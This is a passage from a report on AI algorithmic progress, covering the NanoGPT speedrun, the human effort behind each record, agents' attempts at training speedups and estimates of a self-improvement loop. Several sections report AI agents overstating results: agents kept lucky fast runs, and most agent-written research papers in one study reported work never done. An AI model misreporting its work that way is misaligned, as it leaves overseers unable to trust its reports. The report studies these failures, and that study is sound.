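According to the project's documentation, a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text as one trained with the older optimizer, and Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. This overhead was larger at first. Three records after Muon's introduction, contestants spread the extra work across the eight chips, which helped cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. This is a small example of a new learning method creating room for further speedups elsewhere in the stack.

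### Learning more or running faster

The speedrun sets a target error but lets contestants change the computation used to reach it, so its record times reflect both speedups and better learning methods. The amount of training text helps separate the two. Karpathy's version needed 10 billion word fragments, and the three-minute version needed 0.73 billion. Contestants had cut the text 13.7-fold and the time 15-fold, so the chips processed fragments only about 1.1 times as fast as before.

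That 1.1 is a net figure, because some new methods added work for each fragment and faster code made up for it. Upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes on its own. METR finds that kernel improvements became more common in later records. Even so, nearly all the lasting improvement in the first 15-fold gain came from learning more from each fragment.

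The balance depends on how well optimized the starting code is. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data. Training time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup. The number of training datasets fell 22-fold, so processing each one became about 3.7 times faster. The original version used 32-bit numbers and handled one dataset at a time, which left more room for ordinary speedups than Karpathy's well-optimized code had.

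A contest can also exclude speedups. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses a version of NanoGPT scored by training steps instead of minutes, with the data, batch size and architecture fixed. The starting point takes 3,325 steps, and the only way to lower that number is to make the model learn more per step.

Zanolini and Le include a contest closer to the opposite case, in which people speed up a search used to defend against quantum attacks. The score is the number of verified candidates per second on one chip. It rose from 198 million to 1,036 million in three weeks, a factor of 5.2. One change on the second day raised the score by a factor of 2.6, while the median change raised it by 1.35%. Three weeks is too short to show that the speedups run out, but the largest gains again came early.

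### What a 1% gain costs

Records could keep coming at a steady rate even as they got harder to set, if people were putting more work into each one. In July 2026 METR tried to estimate the human effort behind the 82 records up to April. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who between them had worked on 25 of the records, and asked how long six of those records had taken.

| Record | Time saved | Hours | Hours per 1% |
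|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

METR also used a language model to estimate the hours for every record from the code, the discussion and the logs. The estimates came to 10 hours per 1% gain. They were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1% gain since record 19, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

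The effort needed for the next 1% gain stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, a doubling of efficiency multiplies that effort by 2^β, so here 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. At the rate Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy, the effort would have risen from 16 hours to about 140.

This matters for the feedback loop because a *β* near zero would make the condition *r* > 1 very easy to meet. A nearly exhausted supply of speedups would produce the opposite. The contributors said they had not noticed gains taking longer.

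Their answers also bear on whether computation limits research. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A single run takes a few minutes, so the contest has few of the long waits and expensive tests that may limit research on the largest models.

### Why the cost may be less steady than it looks

METR calls its estimates highly uncertain and doubts that the hours needed per 1% speedup would stay flat over a wider range. Those hours vary 14-fold in the interviews, and six records are too few to show whether the typical number doubled. If it did, *β* would be 1 instead of 0.

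The language model's estimates cover more records but match the contributors' figures poorly. For record 46, the contributor reported 40 hours, much of it spent reading papers and running experiments, while the model's estimate, based on the small change to the code, was about 7 hours. If later records needed more failed attempts that left no trace in the code, the model's estimates would probably not include the extra work.

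Some work also falls outside both estimates. One contributor spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spread over his 18 records, that would add 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average METR got from the interviews. METR doesn't count the work of people who tried but never set a record either, though it is somewhat reassured that 10 of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speedup.

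The contributors mentioned that their tools and intuition improved with practice while the remaining good ideas became rarer, and that these changes roughly cancelled out. If that is right, ideas got harder to find, and the cost stayed flat because researchers became more productive. The *β* in Jones's equation should then be above zero.

Before record 19, a 1% gain cost only about $200. Between the midpoint of that period and the midpoint of the later one, speed rose about 5.7-fold and the cost of a 1% gain rose 12.5-fold, which would give a *β* of about 1.4. This is probably too high as a measure of difficulty, because the early records used research that other people had paid for. METR estimates that an invented idea takes about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as an imported one. A laboratory that had already adopted everything in the published literature would face the higher cost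 from the start.

Small gains are also hard to distinguish from luck. Zanolini and Le point out that contestants choose how many runs to make and which logs to submit. When they compared single training runs of their own small model, renaming a variable counted as an improvement in 8 of 20 trials. The speedrun's statistical test is stricter than that comparison, and the accumulated error seems small. In one case METR describes, a contestant reran the current record and got 86.74 seconds instead of the official 86.10, a difference of 0.7%.

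The ten records after April 2026 together halved the time. Until then, no record since the 19th had cut it by more than 8%, which suggested that large improvements might be over. Zanolini and Le count six cuts of more than 20%, five of them in the first twelve records, so the sixth must have come after METR's data ended.

### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

Improvements found in a 40-second training run are useful to a company only if they also work at larger scales. Muon does, since the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it.

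In a broader test from October 2024, described in the speedrun's documentation, contestants scaled up the whole training recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as large. The larger model matched GPT-2 on a test of commonsense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The recipe thus cut the cost 2.5-fold, whereas it had given a speedup of about 3.4-fold on the small model. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70% of the gain carried over, though the two comparisons use different measures of performance.

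More recent evidence comes from Karpathy's nanochat, a separate project that trains a small chatbot. In January 2026, about three hours of training, costing $73, was enough for his model to beat the original GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), credits the speedrun with many of the latest improvements.

Other improvements probably won't transfer to larger models. Record 18 cut the time from 3.57 to 3.4 minutes by tightening a cap on the model's raw output scores. The speedrun's documentation lists such caps among the methods unlikely to work at larger scales, because they impose extra structure on the model. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* doubts that the contest will help leading laboratories much, comparing it to hobbyists finding better ways to grow common bacteria.

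A 1.5-billion-parameter model and a small chatbot are both far smaller than the leading models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest historical gains grew with scale, so a contest on a tiny model could miss the most valuable methods as well as reward some useless ones.

### Estimates since 2019

The speedrun began with code that was already far better than OpenAI's original. METR cites two estimates of the total improvement since 2019, one by Parker Whitfill and one by Hans Gundlach. Karpathy's nanochat provides a third.

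| Estimate | Measure | Total gain | Average yearly gain over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill | Training time on fixed hardware | 707-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Gundlach | Cost of training | about 75-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Karpathy | Dollars spent, including the effect of better chips | about 600-fold | 2.5-fold |

Karpathy's figure compares $43,000 on 2019 chips with $73 on modern ones. It includes hardware progress, so its closeness to Whitfill's is a coincidence.

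Whitfill and Gundlach both estimate that the number of operations has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. Dividing their totals by this range leaves a further 17- to 26-fold gain in Whitfill's estimate, but only 1.8- to 2.8-fold in Gundlach's. They therefore disagree about how much faster software has made the chips perform each operation.

The two estimates probably differ because they use different starting points. Whitfill holds the hardware fixed and counts gains such as 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, a much faster attention kernel. These gains look very large because software from 2019 would leave most of a modern chip idle. But OpenAI's engineers wrote their software for 2019 chips and probably used those chips much better, so a comparison that starts from the cost of the original run shows a smaller gain from later software. Whitfill's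 number is useful to a laboratory that owns modern chips and wants to know how much good software matters, while Gundlach's is a better estimate of how far software progress has reduced costs over time.

Whichever estimate is right, most of the gain from running operations faster seems to have come before the speedrun began. Over the contest's first 15-fold improvement, the rate at which the chips processed text rose only 1.1-fold. This is the best evidence in the series for the ceiling argument, because ordinary speedups gave a large gain and then, at least for a while, very little, even as learning methods kept the total rising.

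### What a ceiling would look like

The effort behind each gain is better evidence of whether there is a ceiling than a pause in new records. A pause isn't enough to show a ceiling, as the first half of 2025 demonstrated, because people may have stopped trying or may be about to find something.

If Jones's equation holds, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the effort needed for the next 1% gain by the same factor. Near a ceiling, that factor would keep rising, and at the ceiling no amount of effort would produce another 1%. Suppose the gain from a given effort is proportional to the logarithm of the speedup still available, as in the earlier growth model for a capped stack. The table shows how much the effort needed for a 1% gain would then have risen as the speedup went from 15-fold to 30-fold, roughly the range METR studied.

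| Ceiling on the total speedup | Shortest possible training time | Rise in the cost of a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 45 seconds | 100% |
| 100-fold | 27 seconds | 58% |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 seconds | 20% |
| 1 million-fold | 0.003 seconds | 7% |
| None, with *β* at 0 | | 0% |

METR's data could hardly show a 20% rise in cost and might not show a doubling, so the flat cost is compatible with a ceiling not far above the present record. The August record rules out the 60-fold ceiling, but not the others.

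A ceiling could also come from the contest's rules. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.99 minutes, a contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes by changing how the software splits text into fragments. The run didn't count because the rules don't allow that change. If official progress stopped while such changes still helped, speedups would have run out only for the narrow problem the rules define.

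Effort estimates for the records since April would be a much stronger test, because they would double the range that METR covered. At 16 hours per 1%, halving the training time again should have taken about 1,100 hours. A much higher figure would suggest that speedups were becoming scarcer. A lower figure would be harder to interpret, because AI agents now contribute to some records, so human hours no longer measure all the effort.

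## What AI systems are finding now, and how strong the loop is

AI agents already contribute to some speedrun records, but people usually choose the problems and check the results. A self-improvement loop that runs without a growing amount of human effort needs agents that keep finding improvements by themselves.

### An apple tree with high branches

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare research to picking apples. A cheap robot quickly picks the apples on the lower branches but can't reach the higher ones, however long it works. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

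Let *q* be the share of improvements within an agent's reach. A laboratory spends *x* on people, who find improvements at rate *p*, and *y* on agents, which find them at rate *a*. The share of improvements still left to find is

*q* × *e*^(−*px* − *ay*) + (1 − *q*) × *e*^(−*px*)

The first term covers the lower branches, where both people and agents search, and the second covers the higher branches, where only people can. Spending more on agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second.

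Suppose agents can reach 30% of the improvements and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do (*q* = 0.3, *p* = 0.1, *a* = 1).

| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 4 | 29% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |
| 20 | 30% | 86% |

Agents stay ahead of people until spending reaches about 3.4, but a laboratory should switch to people at about 1.35, because from then on people find more per dollar. After the switch, people find the same percentage of what is left with each dollar as they would have without the agents. The agents therefore cause a one-time jump, after which progress continues at its old rate.

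The size of the jump has a limit. Taking the formula's logarithm shows that unlimited spending on agents is worth the same as an extra ln(1/(1 − *q*))/*p* spent on people, which is 3.6 in this example and would be 23 with *q* at 0.9. Running more copies of the agent doesn't raise that limit, and neither does a faster kernel, which makes agents cheaper to run and so raises *a* but doesn't change *q*. In this model, a constant-factor speedup only makes the stall come sooner, and getting past it takes a more capable agent.

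Each new generation of models can reach higher and so gives another jump. To turn this into a feedback loop, Cunningham and Shetty assume that an agent's reach grows with the total number of apples picked so far. Successive generations then sustain themselves if

*f* × *b* > 1

where *f* is the density of apples just above the agent's present reach and *b* is how much reach each apple adds. If the product is 1.2, a rise of 10 in one generation's reach leads to a rise of 12 in the next and 14.4 in the one after. If it is 0.8, the later rises are 8, 6.4 and so on, and the total never passes 50. This is the loop strength *k* again, with the supply of easy improvements written into it.

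Cunningham and Shetty also state the condition in terms of time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Each doubling of one generation's time horizon has to improve research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation's.

Nobody has measured how many improvements are just out of reach. The model also treats the tree as fixed, although a human discovery can create new work for agents, as Muon did by giving contestants new code to speed up. And it leaves out the help AI gives people. For these reasons, Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than a series of jumps.

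### Agents alone on NanoGPT

METR ran a test of this kind in July 2026. It gave six models the code of speedrun record 78, which trained in 85.56 seconds, and let each work alone for up to five days. Each could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 on the chips and on running the model.

The agents' own scores overstated their progress, because the agents kept whichever runs happened to be fast. METR therefore reran their solutions many times and found that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real gains. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%.

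METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes would be good enough to accept. These are the larger ones, with gains estimated during the runs:

| Model | Change | Gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Fewer training steps, with more of them on long passages | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter attention window late in training | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the planned end until the model hits the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
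| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights over recent steps | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the model just before the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of the training text | 0.4% | Good |

The maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be of little use for other models.

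Loading text faster is a pure constant-factor speedup. A new training schedule changes what the model learns, so it counts as a learning method. The agents found improvements of both kinds, but all were small adjustments to things people had already built. Muon alone had made training 1.26 times faster.

Assuming that people need $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, METR estimates that Opus 4.8 is better value than people for budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 for budgets up to $2,300. Those budgets would buy 22 and 15 hours of human work at $150 an hour. The limits depend heavily on the assumed human labour cost per 1% gain. If it is $1,000, both limits fall below $200, and if it is $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

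Cunningham and colleagues point out that performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, as the apple-picking model predicts. Much more improvement was still possible at that point, and by August contestants had cut the record to about 40 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain is about 2% of that improvement.

The test may understate what agents can do. Record 78 already included at least one AI-generated improvement, so some of the easy gains had already been found. Experiments took up 70–90% of most budgets, and METR thinks its setup wasted much of that. METR also did not test Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, or any newer model.

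METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a later result for Fable 5, but it measures people working with AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. METR randomly assigned them to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a small pilot. Its task was to find speedups, so it doesn't show whether the newer model is any better at finding learning methods.

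### Seven hundred trials and one kernel

Agents appear to have done better in two other cases from early 2026. In March, Karpathy let an agent work unsupervised on improving the training code of nanochat, his small chatbot. The project, autoresearch, used one H100 and training runs of about five minutes. Over roughly two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%.

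That is about half a percent per successful change, and 3% of attempts succeeded. Karpathy said the gains were real and added up, and that he had missed them when tuning the code by hand. But most of the changes were new values for existing settings, such as constants in the optimizer. One was a new random seed, which changes only the random numbers a run uses, so part of the gain may have been luck. Karpathy did not consider the changes novel research, and he found the agents timid with open-ended ideas.

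TTT-Discover, from January 2026, keeps training its model while the model works on a single problem. Its version of a kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones but that it executed the strategy better. Like the speedup from AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini, this one is a constant factor.

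Cunningham and Shetty found the same pattern in several tests of code optimization. One of the largest gains, a 142-fold speedup, came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematics library. Two AI-assisted speedrun records came from similar changes. One replaced Python loops with library calls for a gain of 1.2%, and the other merged two chip operations for 0.9%.

### Research without a score

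Each of these tasks has a number to improve, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works. The search for a new learning method often starts without such a number, because someone first has to decide what is worth testing and what result would settle the question.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

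The agent did all the engineering without help, but both of its papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed directions close to those the human authors took, then dismissed them after tests on tiny or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, it added caveats instead of designing better experiments. It left more than half of its model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have prevented either rejection.

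The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, although a repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues contrast this with tasks that a program can score, where agents have sometimes beaten experts. They cite, for example, a report by the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun.

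Newer models had trouble with open-ended work too. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 research problems each, mostly in physics, chemistry and quantum computing. Scientists who had worked on the original studies proposed the problems and set the conditions for success. The agents produced 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. 114 of the papers failed an honesty check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done.

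GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for most of the others. That may be rapid improvement, but GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

Failure at open-ended research would not necessarily stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Agents that are good at raising scores could therefore keep speeding up algorithmic progress as long as there are scores worth raising, even if they remain poor at most other work.

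### The 15% threshold

The same paper tries to measure the whole loop, including the help AI gives to people. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that estimates each AI system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare systems that haven't been run on the same benchmarks. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's list, and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5.

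The calculation follows one extra point round the loop:

1. A model that scores one point higher raises research effort by some fraction *u*.
2. The returns to research, *r*, are about 1, so algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by the same fraction.
3. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For small gains this means that a fraction *u* adds 6.5 × *u* points.

The loop sustains itself if the last step yields more than the one point it started with. For that, *u* must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research over 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

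To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% a point.

Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56. In the simple series from the start of this report, a first gain would then grow to about 2.3 times its size and stop. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

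Cheaper inference could close part of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which more efficient inference lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, who improve both training methods and inference. The strengths of the two loops add, so with the first at 0.56, the second would have to exceed 0.44 for the total to pass 1. Constant-factor speedups would help most in this second loop, but the early stall on NanoGPT suggests that extra spending on agents soon yields little.

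### How far the inputs could move

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and changing any of its inputs could change the answer. The value of *r* assumes that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. In the table, research inputs still triple each year, but the rates of efficiency growth come from other published estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* | Threshold per point |
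|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value used) | 1 | 15% |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.63 | 9% |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate for all software progress) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the last of these, the observed 9% would already exceed the threshold. But research inputs may also have grown faster than assumed, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this increase out because they don't know how large the share is.

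The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computation. Using it here means assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling computation. That assumption fails for scale-dependent methods on fixed hardware, though Davidson expects the effect on the loop to be small.

The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It comes from staff judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, not the model the 16 points come from. Research needs experiments as well as labour, so total research effort should rise by less than staff productivity.

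Other estimates are much lower. Anthropic said in an August report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI, but that this makes AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

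| Estimated effect of AI | Rise per point, over 16 points | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (survey of Anthropic staff) | 9% | 0.56 |
| Under 2 times (Anthropic, August 2026) | under 4% | under 0.28 |
| 1.6 times (engineering only) | 3% | 0.19 |
| 1.15–1.2 times (all AI progress) | about 1% | 0.06–0.07 |

These estimates refer to different dates and models, so the lower rows are only approximate. They suggest that the loop was well below its threshold on average.

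However, an average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold rise had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would have been 17% a point, which is above the threshold. The 1.8-fold speedup in METR's pilot allows a rough check. It amounts to 15% a point if Fable 5 scores 4 points more than Opus 4.6, but only 10% if the gap is 6 points, about as much as the best score on the index rose from February to June 2026. Speeding up a script is also the kind of work where AI helps most, so the effect on all research is probably smaller.

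The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9, so a one-point difference between two models could easily be noise. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so a point near 160 may not represent the same improvement as a point near 140.

Unequal units may distort the calculation, because the 6.5 comes from many models over a long period and the 9% comes from one recent period. If both figures covered the same models, any stretching of the scale would cancel out.

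### Signs of a stronger loop

Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, relies on ratings by the company's own models. People still supervised the work.

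Even if Claude had done its 26% instantly, that alone would have made research only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's formula. The share's growth since February is more striking than its level, but it can't continue at that pace for long because a share can't exceed 100%.

Claude's judgement seems to have improved too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude did as well or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the improvement carries over to whole projects, it is progress on the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found, though choosing one good step is easier than noticing after three days that a project needs a new direction.

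In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on access inside the company, METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also found AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent more of it. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

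The assessment is hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since that would require the pace to keep rising on fixed chips and staff. METR's finding is still hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates in the table above. But it could be consistent with the stall on NanoGPT, because laboratories now get new models every few months, and a series of one-time jumps could look like steady acceleration.

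The change is even sharper in OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models that the company had tested on passages from its own code. The prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Better methods could explain the faster decline, but so could larger training runs or training data more similar to OpenAI's code. The period of faster decline is also short enough that the acceleration may be temporary.

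In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had usually been too high. But he also said that computation may still be the most important resource for AI research.

If training runs were smaller than outsiders thought, better learning must account for more of the progress. Faster kernels don't change the number of operations, so they could have helped only indirectly, by making experiments faster.

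None of this shows whether people or AI systems came up with the better methods. If an AI system devised an optimizer or architecture that spread to very large models, as Muon did, that would be much better evidence of a lasting loop than any number of faster kernels.
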